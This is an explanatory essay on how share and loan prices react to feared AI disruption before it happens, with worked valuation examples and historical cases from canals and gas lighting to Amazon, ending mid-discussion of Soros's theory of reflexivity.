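# How Financial Markets Price In AI Disruption Before It Happens, and Whether That Causes Instability

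## Why a company can lose half its value before it loses a customer

A share is a claim on the cash a company will pay its owners for as long as the company lasts. For most large companies, most of that cash is many years away, so today's share price depends mainly on what investors believe about the distant future. When those beliefs change, the price can change the same day, whatever the company's current sales are. Repricing is a lasting change in the price of a share or loan caused by new beliefs about its future.

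Artificial intelligence (AI) has given investors many reasons to revise their expectations. Early in 2026, for instance, software shares fell steeply on fears that new AI tools would reduce future revenue. Software firms are incumbents, established companies whose business a new technology may replace. AI builders are the companies that develop AI models or supply the chips, data centers and computing those models run on. Their share prices depend on the far future at least as much as those of incumbents.

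### What a share is worth

A hundred dollars due next year is worth less than a hundred dollars now. The holder could have earned something on the money in the meantime, and the payment might not arrive. Investors allow for both by marking down future money at a yearly rate, the discount rate. At 9%, 100 dollars due in one year is worth 100 ÷ 1.09, or about 92 dollars today. The same sum due in twenty years is worth about 18 dollars. The value of a company to its owners is the sum of all its expected payments after this markdown, which economists call their present value:

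V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here V is the value today, C₁ is the cash expected in year one, C₂ the cash expected in year two, and r is the discount rate. If the cash grows at a steady yearly rate g, each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as r is larger than g, the endless sum shrinks to a short formula, which textbooks call the Gordon growth model after the economist Myron Gordon:

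V = C₁/(r − g)

Suppose a firm will earn $100 million next year and pay all of it to its owners. If earnings grow 4% a year and investors use a discount rate of 9%, the firm is worth $100 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or $2 billion.

Now suppose investors come to believe that in every year, starting with this one, there is a 5% chance that AI wipes the firm out and leaves its owners nothing. The chance that the firm is still alive in year ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 60%. By year twenty it is about 36%. Expected cash in the first year drops from 100 million to 95 million, and each later term is now the one before it multiplied by 0.95 × 1.04/1.09. The sum becomes:

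V = (0.95 × 100)/(1.09 − 0.95 × 1.04) = 95/0.102 ≈ 931 million dollars

The firm has lost 53% of its value, even though it has not lost a customer and still has a 95% chance of earning the planned 100 million next year.

The fall is still large if the firm is perfectly safe for five years and faces the 5% yearly risk only after that. The first five years of earnings supplied 2,000 × [1 − (1.04/1.09)⁵], or about 419 million, of the original value, and later earnings supplied the other 1,581 million. The risk shrinks that later part in the same proportion as it shrank the whole firm before, to 931/2,000 of its original value, or about 736 million. Adding back the safe 419 million gives 1,155 million. The firm is now worth 42% less, even though its earnings for the next five years are unchanged.

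Total ruin is a harsh assumption. If AI only halved the firm's earnings when it struck, with a 5% risk each year from the start, the firm would be worth about 1,466 million, a fall of 27%. The example also leaves out the incumbents that will earn more because of AI.

Real share prices depend on the distant future even more than the example firm's does. About 63% of that firm's original value comes from earnings more than ten years away. For the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs put the figure at about 75%, close to a 25-year high, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets* (2026). The same analysts estimated that cutting assumed long-term growth by one percentage point would lower the combined value of these companies by about 15%. The short formula gives nearly the same answer, since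 cutting growth from 4% to 3% lowers the example firm's value from 2,000 million to 1,667 million, or 17%. The analysts estimated a fall of 29% for high-growth companies and 10% for slow growers. This also follows from the formula, because fast growers have a smaller gap between r and g, so widening it by one point lowers their value by a larger percentage. Yet only 5% of S&P 500 companies discussed financial measures more than five years out on their recent earnings calls, so companies give investors very little guidance about the years that account for most of their value.

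### Three reasons for a falling price

A company's share price can fall because investors expect less cash from the company, because they apply a higher discount rate to the same cash, or because some holders have to sell. Only the first reflects a judgment that AI will hurt the business. Investors may apply a higher discount rate because interest rates have risen or because they want more reward for bearing risk, and holders may have to sell for reasons unrelated to the company.

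Nobody can tell from the price alone whether investors fear ruin, discount future earnings more heavily, or expect slower growth. In the example, a 5% yearly chance of ruin brought the company's value to 931 million. Investors who see no such danger but raise their discount rate from 9% to 14.7% get the same value, because 1.09 divided by 0.95 is 1.147, so each year's earnings are reduced by the same amount. So do investors who keep the 9% rate but expect earnings to shrink by 1.7% a year instead of growing by 4%. Strategists at Goldman Sachs interpreted the fall in software shares as a sign that investors expected slower growth, which is sensible but needs evidence other than the price.

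Forced selling leaves evidence, but it appears late. To look for it, researchers first calculate a share's abnormal return, which is its actual return minus the return expected that day from its usual relation to the market. If a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and it drops 10% on a day when the market drops 2%, its expected return is −2.4% and its abnormal return is −7.6%. An event study measures abnormal returns in a short window around a dated piece of news, such as the launch of an AI product.

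Coval and Stafford (2005), in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets*, measured abnormal return more simply, by subtracting the market's return from the share's. They studied US mutual funds from 1980 to 2004. A fund whose investors withdraw money usually has little spare cash and cannot easily borrow, so it sells shares. They counted a fund as a forced seller of a share if it had lost more than 5% of its assets to withdrawals and was cutting its holding. From the number of forced sellers, they subtracted the number of funds that were buying the share because of large inflows. When the difference was at least 15% of the share's fund owners, the share's abnormal return over the quarter averaged −10.1%. It regained 6.15% over the following year. Prices also fell after equally widespread sales by funds under no particular pressure, but they did not recover, as one would expect if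 those managers were selling on real bad news.

A rebound, then, suggests that sellers had pushed the price too low. However, the 6.15% recovery is barely statistically significant, and it takes up to a year to appear, so it can't help anyone interpret a sell-off as it happens. Some selling that looks forced is also informed, because fund managers choose which shares to sell. *The Information in Fire Sales*, a later study, reports that managers facing withdrawals tended to sell shares that other investors were already betting against, and that these shares fell further and stayed down.

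Separating the effect of lower expected cash from that of a higher discount rate is harder still, and economists have disagreed about it for decades, even for the market as a whole. Cochrane (2011), in his *Presidential Address* to the American Finance Association, concluded that all the variation in the ratio of share prices to dividends seems to correspond to changing discount rates. But De la O and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, used survey forecasts and found that expected growth in cash accounts for at least 93% of the variation in the same ratio for the S&P 500.

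Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measures investors' expectations. The older approach infers them from what happened afterwards. High prices have tended to precede poor returns and have been a bad guide to dividend growth. De la O and Myers instead used forecasts made at the time, which moved with prices even when the forecasts later proved wrong. Both findings can be true if investors are often mistaken about future cash flows. According to the investment site Firstlinks, Hillenbrand and McCarthy found that discount rates explain about 75% of temporary price swings, which last up to a decade or so, while lasting shifts in growth explain 74% of the movement over 150 years.

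De la O and Myers found that short-term expectations, not long-term ones, account for most of the movement in price ratios, which fits poorly with the usual story about AI. Their evidence covers the whole market, where no single technology threatened a particular industry, so it does not rule out a sell-off driven by fears about the 2030s. But it means such a sell-off would be unusual and needs its own evidence.

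In *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables* (2022, revised 2025), Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen tried to split individual market falls into their causes. They took inflation-adjusted interest rates from bond markets, estimated the extra return investors want for holding shares from option prices, and used analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate future cash flows. By their account, the falls of 2008 and early 2020 came from lower expected earnings and investors demanding more reward for risk, while the fall of 2022 came from higher interest rates. The method is about as good as any available, but it assumes that forecast growth about three years out is a fair guide to growth in all later years. This matters for AI because investors may fear harm that begins only in year six, like the delayed danger in the example. Those forecasts would not change, and the method would attribute the resulting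 fall in share prices to a higher discount rate.

Even a visible change in interest rates is hard to interpret. *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) points out that rates can move because expected growth has changed, because uncertainty has changed, or because people discount the future differently. Only the last of these passes one for one into the rate at which investors discount shares. If AI makes people expect faster growth, it can raise interest rates and expected profits together.

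### Why lenders see the same news differently

Most companies have lenders as well as owners. A lender receives at most the promised interest and repayment, and the owners keep anything beyond that. If the company's assets are worth less than its debts, the owners can walk away, and the lender takes what is left. The economist Robert Merton built a theory of loan prices on this arrangement in *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973). In effect, the owners hold an option to hand over the company instead of repaying. Euromoney's *A model is simply a tool* describes the lenders as having sold them that option in return for the credit spread, which is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond of the same length.

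Suppose the 2,000 million dollar firm owes 800 million, due in a year, and ignore interest. The owners' stake is worth 1,200 million. After news about AI, investors conclude that the firm is equally likely to master the technology and be worth 3,500 million or lose out to it and be worth 500 million. On average the firm is still worth 2,000 million. The owners will end up with either 2,700 million or nothing, an average of 1,350 million, so they have gained 150 million. The lenders will get either 800 million or 500 million, an average of 650 million, so the greater uncertainty alone has lost them the same 150 million.

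The effect on credit spreads can be large. If a company has a 5% chance of ruin each year, its lenders would recover nothing, and government bonds pay 4%, a lender needs about 9.5% interest on a one-year loan to match the government bond on average. That is a spread of about 5.5 percentage points, before any extra return for taking the risk.

But a share never falls due, while a loan might last five or six years. Although a danger that starts after year five took 42% off the example firm's value, it would barely affect a loan due in year four, provided the firm can repay without borrowing again. Lenders therefore have some reason to stay calm while shareholders sell. In *AI disruption in private credit*, Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements found a similar pattern in US data. Investors had paid a premium for software shares a few years earlier, but by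 the end of 2025 they valued them less highly than shares in the wider technology sector. Software companies were nevertheless paying about the same spreads on their loans as other borrowers. Avalos and colleagues note that lenders may have picked sound borrowers, or that competition to lend may have made them careless. Either way, a narrow spread leaves a lender little income to absorb losses.

### Where the loans are

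Much of the lending exposed to AI takes place outside ordinary banks. Leveraged loans are tradable loans to companies that already carry much debt. Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies and that do not trade on a public market. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, estimated in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) that private credit totaled between 1.5 and 2 trillion dollars at the end of 2024, about the same as the leveraged loan market. The FSB put US private credit at around 1 trillion dollars, while *Funding Risks*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's spring 2026 stability report, puts it at 1.4 trillion, or 10% of the debt of US companies outside finance. The FSB's members struggle to measure this lending because they do not share a definition of it.

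Bad news shows up faster in the value of leveraged loans because they trade more than private loans do. A leveraged loan's market price can drop within hours, while a private loan's value is usually its manager's own estimate, which the manager may revise only every few months.

Business development companies (BDCs) are the part of private credit that outsiders can see best. A BDC is a US fund that lends to small and mid-sized companies and publishes the value of each loan every quarter. Avalos and colleagues counted about 170 of them, with about $550 billion in assets. Investors in a BDC listed on a stock exchange leave by selling their shares to someone else, so the fund doesn't need to find cash. Other BDCs buy back shares from investors who want to leave. According to the Federal Reserve, most of these planned to limit such withdrawals to 5% of the fund's net assets per quarter. The limit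 exists because the loans are hard to sell quickly, and a wave of withdrawals could otherwise force a BDC to sell them.

A collateralized loan obligation (CLO) buys many leveraged loans, or sometimes private ones, and pays for them by selling ranked claims on the whole pool. Holders of the lowest-ranked claims take the first losses and earn the most if there are none, while holders of the highest-ranked lose money only after everyone below them has lost everything. This ranking protects the top holders well when borrowers fail for unrelated reasons, but less well when one cause, such as a new AI product, hits many borrowers at once.

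### Two questions

Expectations of AI could damage an economy before AI itself does, mainly through lending. A fall in share prices does not by itself put companies out of business, and it may even be useful if it steers money away from firms with poor prospects. The danger is a reflexive credit crunch, in which lenders who fear losses refuse new loans to companies that would otherwise have survived, and the failures that follow seem to confirm the fear. Financial professionals named AI more often than any other risk in the Federal Reserve's autumn 2026 survey, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Many of them, though, had in mind high share prices, cyberattacks and complicated financing rather than the ruin of incumbents.

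The other question is whether share prices affect what AI companies build, how fast they release it, and how much they spend on making it safe. A highly valued company can raise money cheaply, pay its staff in stock and buy its rivals, while one whose shares are falling may have to show revenue sooner than it had planned.

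## 1840s to 2018: earlier technologies that moved share prices before they spread

Investors marked down the shares of established companies on news of new technology long before AI. They did this to British canals and gas companies, perhaps to the large US corporations of the early 1970s, and to the grocers, pharmacies and health insurers that Amazon seemed to threaten in 2017 and 2018. We now know enough about each case to ask whether the early price moved in the right direction, by the right amount and at the right time.

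### British canals and the railways

Canals carried most of Britain's inland freight in the 1820s, and the best of them were very profitable. In December 1824 the *Gentleman's Magazine* printed a list of canal share prices, which Edwin Pratt reproduced in *British Canals* (1906). A share in the Trent and Mersey Canal cost £2,200 and paid £75 a year, and a share in the Coventry Canal cost £1,300 and paid £44 plus a bonus. Excluding bonuses, both shares yielded about 3.4% a year, not much more than British government bonds paid at the time.

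Yet the threat from railways was already public. The promoters of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had issued their prospectus that October. The line, completed in 1830, was the first to compete directly with canals, according to *Attitudes to Investment Risk Amongst West Midland Canal and Railway Company Investors* (Hudson, 2001).

As a rough calculation, a buyer in 1824 who wanted a 3.4% return and expected a £75 annual dividend to last for ever would have paid £2,200 for the share. The first twenty years of dividends account for 49% of that price, and dividends after 1844 account for the other 51%. An investor who knew that railways would halve the dividend after twenty years should therefore have paid about a quarter less, or about half as much if they expected the dividend to stop altogether then.

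Canal shares lost value over decades, with no single day's fall to measure, partly because the threat took a long time to become clear. Hudson writes that investors at first saw railways as feeders that would bring goods to the waterways, and many canals traded profitably until the 1840s. Dougherty (2018), in a thesis on railway goods traffic, found that most early lines were open to independent carriers. Railway companies did not begin to carry goods themselves and shut those carriers out until the 1840s.

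Freight charges then fell quickly. In June 1840 three canal companies met in Manchester to consider the Coventry Canal's request for lower charges on cloth, after a railway had announced its own plans, according to the local history *The Macclesfield Canal Company*. Between Braunston and Birmingham, canal companies had to cut their charges by 2s 6d to 5s a ton to keep their trade, the Tring Local History Museum reports. Railways eventually took control of about a third of the canal mileage, often because the canal companies wanted to sell.

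The fall is also hard to measure because the records are incomplete. Trading in canal shares remained local long after railway shares had a national market. In *Rule Britannia!*, Acheson, Hickson and colleagues (2009) built an index of London share prices from 1825 to 1870 that includes 63 canal companies, but on average they found a price for a canal share in only three months out of four. Dividends are an imperfect substitute for prices. In *'Veritable gold mines before the arrival of railway competition'*, Arnold and McCartney (2011) caution that dividends are a good sign of earnings only where companies keep and publish proper accounts, which early companies did not always do.

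Still, the 1824 prices show that investors reacted late to the railway. They were paying almost as much for canal income as for government income when the competing railway already had a name, a route and a prospectus.

### Gas shares and Edison's announcement

Gas shareholders made the opposite mistake. By the 1870s gas lit most British cities, and trustees considered gas shares among the safest investments. The known alternative, the arc lamp, was much too bright for a living room. To replace gas indoors, an inventor had to "subdivide" the electric light, that is, run many small lamps from one current.

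Gas company shares had already been through one panic, in July 1877, over a Russian engineer's improved arc lamp, the Jablochkoff candle. The Spectator, a London weekly, reported at the time that one company's shares had fallen 16% and that the average fall was about 8%. Investors then calmed down. In early October 1878, lighting the Avenue de l'Opéra in Paris with electricity still cost twelve times as much as lighting it with gas.

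On Tuesday, October 8, 1878, *The Times* published a message from Thomas Edison, newly famous for inventing the phonograph, saying he had solved the subdivision of the electric light. The paper printed it alongside a New York newspaper's report that his light would cost about a twentieth as much as gas. Edison would not give any details of his method until he had his patents. Many gas shares fell by 5% to 10% that week, and *The Spectator* wondered why they had not fallen by half. It reasoned that if the report was right, the gasworks would become nearly useless and their trained staff would know little about the new business. But it also thought that gas companies had the money and the pipes to become electric companies themselves.

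The fall continued for at least two more weeks. The Lyttelton Times' *Fall in Gas Shares* (1879), printed in New Zealand, compared prices from late August with those of October 25. Based on the midpoint of each quoted range, stock in the London gas company fell 18% and Imperial Continental, which lit cities abroad, fell 23%. One class of stock in the Gas Light and Coke Company, the largest in London, fell 17%. The same company's 10% preference stock, whose holders received their dividend before ordinary shareholders, fell only 9%.

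Edison was only partly responsible for this. The City of Glasgow Bank had failed on October 2, which shook British markets generally. The gas panic also began before *The Times* went to press. On Monday, October 7, Edison's agent in London, George Gouraud, cabled him that there was "panic in gas shares". A writer in *Nature* dated the start of the losses to August and partly blamed visitors to that year's Paris exhibition, who came home with exaggerated ideas about the lights. Without daily prices for gas shares and the wider market, nobody can calculate an abnormal return for the announcement.

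The size of the fall can still be checked against what followed. The Gas Light and Coke stock that fell 17% could pay at most 7% a year on its face value. If it paid that maximum, a buyer in August earned 5.3% a year. At that discount rate, a 17% fall would be justified if investors learned that the company would pay full dividends for another 34 years, until about 1912, and then nothing.

Gas shares did far better. The engineers' magazine IEEE-USA InSight called Edison's announcement "woefully premature", and he did not have a practical lamp until late 1879. Gas shares had already been rising for weeks by early that year, according to *Nature*'s *Gas Versus Electricity*, which found no discovery that justified the scare. John Munro's *Heroes of the Telegraph* (1891) records that the shares regained their old value.

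When a reporter saw working lamps at Edison's laboratory in December 1879, London gas shares fell again, but only by 5% to 10%. The panic was milder than the last one even though the evidence was much better, and The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* (1880) said this was because shareholders had learned from the earlier panic. Klein writes for the History website that gas stocks in the United States fell 15% in a month, while $100 shares in Edison's own company were selling for $4,500.

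In February 1892, more than thirteen years after the panic, the chairman of the Gas Light and Coke Company announced a 12% dividend. The Open University's *It's 1892, and the future's bright for gas lighting* (2017) reprints a newspaper account of the meeting. Fewer than 1.25% of the company's customers used electric light. The company had lost about £4,000 of yearly income since 1889 in the part of London's West End where electric lighting was most common, but its income across its whole district had grown by £92,000 in the past year. Gas companies also promoted gas for cooking and heating, and coin-operated meters let them sell to households they would not have trusted with credit. The number of British gas customers tripled and gas sales doubled between 1890 and 1914, according to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025). Electricity eventually replaced gas lighting, but the company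 kept trading until the government nationalized it in 1949.

People who bought electric shares did much worse. In 1882 British electrical companies raised £2.2 million from the public, about half of it for Anglo-American Brush and the licensees that had bought rights to its arc lamps. That August the Brush directors paid out the money from selling those rights as a special dividend, with bonuses for themselves. This left the company little to improve its equipment or help its licensees, and in December it demanded more money from shareholders. Shares in its most important licensee fell from £12 in June to £3 by the end of the year. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had closed, and together they had returned less than a tenth of their shareholders' cash. The investors were right about the technology but lost their money to bad management. *Shorting the Future?* (Kennedy and Delargy,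 2020) found that competition from gas had no perceptible effect on the crash.

### The US market in 1973 and 1974

The S&P 500 fell by almost half between January 1973 and October 1974. The usual explanation is the rise in oil prices that began in October 1973, together with inflation and recession. Boyan Jovanovic and two co-authors proposed that share prices fell because investors saw the computer revolution coming.

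Greenwood and Jovanovic set out the idea in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (1999), and Hobijn and Jovanovic turned it into a model with evidence in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001). The idea assumes that investors understood by early 1973 that information technology (IT) would transform business. It also assumes that large established firms would resist IT because their equipment, training and employees' interests were tied to the old way of working, and that takeovers did not work well enough to force these firms to change until the 1980s.

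News of a new technology can lower the total value of the stock market even when the technology will help the economy. Shares of companies that own machines it will make obsolete fall at once. The companies that will gain are still private or do not exist yet, so they have no public shares that could rise to offset the fall. Intel had developed its second microprocessor by late 1972, but Microsoft did not sell shares to the public until 1986.

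*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of all listed US companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed near that level for a decade. By 1996 it had reached 132%, and companies already listed on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. The S&P 500 fell from 19.5 times earnings in December 1972 to 7.5 times two years later. If companies had paid out all their earnings, the constant-growth formula for present value would imply that the discount rate exceeded expected growth by about 5 percentage points before the fall and 13 after it.

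The best evidence comes from comparing industries. Shares fell most in the industries that used IT most intensively, and service companies did worse than many manufacturers. Shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others. Households also saved less even though their shares had lost so much value, which makes sense if they expected to be richer later. From 1974 to 1982, small companies' shares outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four, which is what we would expect if large firms were the ones resisting computers.

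Jovanovic rejects the oil explanation partly on theoretical grounds. Oil was a small part of most companies' costs, and an oil shock should reduce current earnings more than later ones, so share prices should have fallen less than earnings. That reasoning works if investors expected oil to become cheap again. If they expected it to stay expensive, they had reason to write down factories and machines designed for cheap fuel. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2010) make this case in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973–74*. They too argue that new technology made old equipment obsolete, but in their account the technology saved energy and companies adopted it because oil prices rose. They still have to explain why shares in the heaviest users of oil did not fall further than other shares.

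Inflation is another possible explanation. *Inflation, Rational Valuation and the Market* (Modigliani and Cohn, 1979) argued that investors were discounting future profits at interest rates raised by inflation, but overlooking that inflation would raise those profits too. It estimated that this mistake had reduced share prices to half their proper level by the late 1970s. The theory also accounts for the recovery after inflation fell in the 1980s, the same period in which the new computer companies were joining the market.

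The IT explanation also lacks a dated announcement after which the shares of threatened companies fell, and it requires investors to have understood the microprocessor's importance within about a year of its appearance. British shares fell even further than American ones, then more than doubled during 1975, although nothing about computers had changed. The comparison between industries is useful evidence, but it shows only that IT may have affected which shares fell most, not that it caused the whole market to fall.

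Even if Hobijn and Jovanovic are right, investors were more than ten years early and may have been too gloomy. Firms that had joined the stock market before 1935 did lose ground faster, with their share of its total value falling 2.2% a year until the early 1970s and 3.4% a year after 1974. But large companies as a group adapted, helped by hostile takeovers and stock options for managers, and by 1990 they had regained their 1968 position relative to small ones.

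### Amazon as a threat to whole industries

On June 16, 2017, Amazon announced that it would buy the grocery chain Whole Foods for $13.7 billion. That day Kroger's shares fell 9%, Costco's 7%, and Target's and Walmart's about 5% each. Together the four companies lost roughly $20 billion in value, more than Amazon was paying for Whole Foods, which had only about 460 stores. Investors were evidently pricing in what Amazon might later do to the grocery business. Kroger's fall is the hardest to interpret because its shares had dropped 19% the day before, after its own profit warning.

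On January 30, 2018, Amazon, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and the bank JPMorgan Chase said they would form a company, later named Haven, to improve health care for their own employees. They had no product, no chief executive and no detailed plan. Among health insurers, UnitedHealth's shares fell about 4% that day, Anthem's 5% and Cigna's 7%, while the S&P 500 fell 1%. On June 28 Amazon said it would buy PillPack, an online pharmacy that sorts customers' pills into packets by dose. Walgreens shares fell 10%, CVS's 6% and Rite Aid's 11%.

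Within a year of the Whole Foods announcement, Kroger, Costco, Walmart and Target all traded above their prices from the day before it. They had built up their own online ordering and delivery, much as *The Spectator* had hoped the gas companies would adopt electricity. Haven closed in early 2021 without changing the insurance business, and by then UnitedHealth's shares were far above their January 2018 price.

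Pharmacy shares fell in 2018 mostly because investors feared competition from Amazon, which turned out to matter little in the chains' later decline. Walgreens shares cost about $66 before the PillPack announcement and climbed well past that again in late 2018, but private investors bought the company in 2025 for a little over $11 a share. Rite Aid went bankrupt in 2023. Investors who sold on the news avoided these losses. But Amazon opened its own pharmacy service only in late 2020 and took a small part of the market. The chains suffered more from lower payments for prescriptions, lawsuits over opioid painkillers and, at Walgreens, an expensive move into doctors' clinics.

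### Why shares in a new technology can rise and then fall

Shares in companies that introduce a new technology are often more volatile than shares in the companies they threaten. Brush and its licensees collapsed in 1882, and the telecom companies that had borrowed heavily to build internet networks collapsed in the early 2000s. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows that this pattern, usually attributed to irrational investors, can also appear when investors are rational.

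In their model, a few small firms first try a technology whose productivity nobody knows, and everyone learns from the results. If the technology looks productive enough, the rest of the economy adopts it.

At the start, uncertainty about a firm's growth makes its shares more valuable. Suppose a firm will earn $100 million next year, the discount rate is 9%, and its earnings will grow at either 0% or 6% a year with equal probability. Dividing next year's earnings by the discount rate minus the growth rate gives a value of $1,111 million at 0% growth and $3,333 million at 6%, an average of $2,222 million. A firm certain to grow at 3% would be worth only $1,667 million. The average growth rate is the same, but high growth adds more value than low growth takes away.

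While the technology is small, investors can mostly ignore its risk, because its failure would hardly affect the rest of what they own. As adoption becomes likely, they face a risk they cannot diversify away, because everyone's income will soon depend on how productive the technology is. They therefore want a higher return. If the discount rate in the example rises from 9% to 11%, the two possible values become $909 million and $2,000 million. Their average falls 35% to $1,455 million, without any bad news about the firm. Shares in older companies also lose value, because their fortunes now depend on the same technology.

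So the price first rises, on good results and high uncertainty, and later falls as the risk spreads to the whole economy. This pattern is visible only in hindsight, among technologies that succeeded. Investors could not have profited from it because they did not know in advance which technologies would be adopted. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in US share prices from 1830 to 1861, when railroads spread, and from 1992 to 2005, when the internet did.

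Their theory and a mania would both produce a rise and fall in share prices, so that pattern alone cannot distinguish them. Their theory also predicts that shares in the new technology will become more volatile and move more closely with the rest of the market as adoption approaches. It requires the fall to come from a higher discount rate, so it does not describe Brush, whose directors had handed out the company's cash.

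### The price of being displaced

A related argument in *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) helps explain why incumbents' shares can fall by more than their expected losses. Innovation can make an economy richer while making many of the people in it poorer. The gains go largely to new firms and to younger workers with up-to-date skills, while existing firms lose profits and older workers' skills lose value. People cannot insure against this by making a deal with the winners in advance, because many of the winners have not yet been born or started their companies.

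A person whose job is at risk from a new technology will pay extra for a share that does well if the technology succeeds, and will want a discount on one that does badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of displacement, and investors value a dollar twice as highly if it happens, because they will be poorer. An incumbent's share pays $100 without displacement and $40 with it, or $94 on average. A newcomer's share pays $10 without displacement and $200 with it, or $29 on average. Ignoring interest, investors will pay only about $89 for the incumbent's share but about $45 for the newcomer's.

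Gârleanu and colleagues used the idea to explain a long-standing puzzle: shares with high prices relative to their companies' assets have tended to earn lower returns than cheap ones. If shares in expensive growth companies protect their owners against displacement, investors will accept a lower return on them. In the example, a buyer of the newcomer's share should expect to lose money on average, as people do on fire insurance. A high share price for a company with a new technology therefore does not prove that investors expect the company to do well.

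The theory assumes that investors can tell which companies offer protection. People who bought Brush shares in 1882 could reasonably have seen them as a hedge against the ruin of gas companies, but the gas companies survived and the shares lost nearly all their value.

### How the early prices turned out

| Episode | News | Early fall | What happened next | Early price in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
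| Canals | Railway prospectus, 1824 | No sharp fall on record | Railways took over goods traffic in the 1840s | Too high for years |
| Gas | Edison's claim, October 1878 | About 17–23% in two months for three leading stocks, partly for other reasons | Practical lamp in late 1879; gas sales still growing in 1914 | Right that electricity would come, but far too low |
| US market | Microprocessor, early 1970s (disputed) | Almost half | New computer firms joined the market in the 1980s | If IT was the cause, more than ten years early |
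| Grocers | Whole Foods, June 2017 | 5–9% in a day | Grocers expanded online | Too low |
| Insurers | Haven, January 2018 | 4–7% in a day | Haven closed in 2021 | Too low |
| Pharmacies | PillPack, June 2018 | 6–11% in a day | Walgreens and Rite Aid collapsed, mainly for other reasons | Right direction, mostly for the wrong reason |

In most of these cases investors overestimated how quickly incumbents would suffer and underestimated how well they would adapt. That can't be treated as a general rule, because the cases are not a random sample. People remember the gas panic because electric light did arrive and Edison was famous. Most scares over inventions that came to nothing have been forgotten, and counting them would make early falls in share prices look even less reliable as a sign of disruption.

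Other omissions have the opposite effect. Cases in which investors ignored a threat are easily forgotten because there was no dramatic fall in share prices. An engineer at Kodak built a digital camera in 1975, but Kodak's shares did not peak until 1997, and the company went bankrupt in 2012. Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau found something similar for the 1920s, when electricity and the car were spreading. Looking back from 1998, they found that New York shares had been somewhat overvalued before the crash of 1929, but that the excess was concentrated in older companies, while the newcomers of the 1920s turned out to be worth their prices.

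Price records are also incomplete. Earlier indices of British shares mainly covered companies that survived and traded often, so Acheson and colleagues built a new one. Their index still omits 367 securities that had been listed for less than a year, 160 of them issued by railways. A fair test of early repricing would start with a list of announcements drawn up before anyone knew the outcome and follow every exposed company, including those whose shares did not move.

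## The 1980s to 2012: how falling prices cut off credit

The gas panic of 1878 took no cash out of the gas companies, so they could carry on until investors changed their minds. A company with a loan due soon, or a fund whose investors can withdraw their money, may not be able to wait. Between 1983 and 2012, economists worked out several ways that falling prices, or just the fear of them, can stop lenders from lending.

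### Runs by investors who can leave early

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained how depositors can ruin a bank whose loans are sound. They assumed that people don't know in advance when they will need their money, and that the best investments pay off only if left alone for a long time. A bank can help by pooling everyone's savings. It promises a fair return to those who withdraw early and funds this by paying slightly less to those who wait.

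*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. A hundred people deposit $1 each, and the bank puts the money into 100 projects, each of which returns $1 if stopped after one period or $2 after two. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after the first period. Twenty-five people need their money then, so the bank stops 32 projects to pay them $32. The other 68 projects grow to $136, which gives each of the remaining 75 depositors $1.81.

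A depositor who can wait therefore gains by waiting, as long as most others wait too. If 60 people withdraw, the bank has to stop about 77 projects, and the rest produce only $1.16 for each person who stayed, less than the $1.28 they could have had by withdrawing. Anyone who expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw does better by withdrawing too. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank stops every project and still runs out of money after paying 78 people.

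Almost anything can start a run if depositors see it and know that others see it. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw, because they expect others to believe it. Diamond and Dybvig contrasted this with the economist Irving Fisher's older view that depositors run because the bank's assets have lost value. News about AI could both lower the value of a loan and make each investor in a fund expect the others to withdraw.

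A bank can prevent the run by limiting withdrawals. If it will pay only 25 people early, patient depositors know they will get $1.81 if they wait, so they have no reason to hurry. This works well only when the bank knows how many people will need cash early. Otherwise a limit stops some of them from withdrawing, which is why governments insure deposits and central banks lend to banks in trouble.

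Many BDCs apply the same remedy by limiting withdrawals to 5% per quarter, but their investors are uninsured. However, these investors own a share of the fund's loans rather than a claim to a fixed amount, so they have less reason to rush to withdraw if the fund values its loans accurately. If the fund still values loans at 100 when they would sell for 90, the first investors to leave receive too much and the rest bear the loss.

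### Soros on prices that change the facts

The investor George Soros published a broader theory in his 1987 book *The Alchemy of Finance*. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) recalls basing it on two principles. People understand the world imperfectly, which he called fallibility, and their mistaken views can change the world they are trying to understand, which he called reflexivity. These principles replaced most economists' assumptions that investors' expectations were rational and that market prices reflected the available information.

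His original example was the boom in conglomerates, companies that grew in the late 1960s by buying unrelated businesses. Suppose a conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, which investors value at 30 times earnings, or $30 each. It buys another company that also earns $10 million but that investors value at only 10 times earnings, or $100 million. The conglomerate pays with 3.33 million new shares. It now earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, so earnings per share rise from $1.00 to $1.50 although neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for good management may push the share price up further, which lets the conglomerate issue fewer shares for its next purchase. If the shares fall to 10 times earnings, the same purchase no longer raises earnings per share, and the growth that justified the high price stops.

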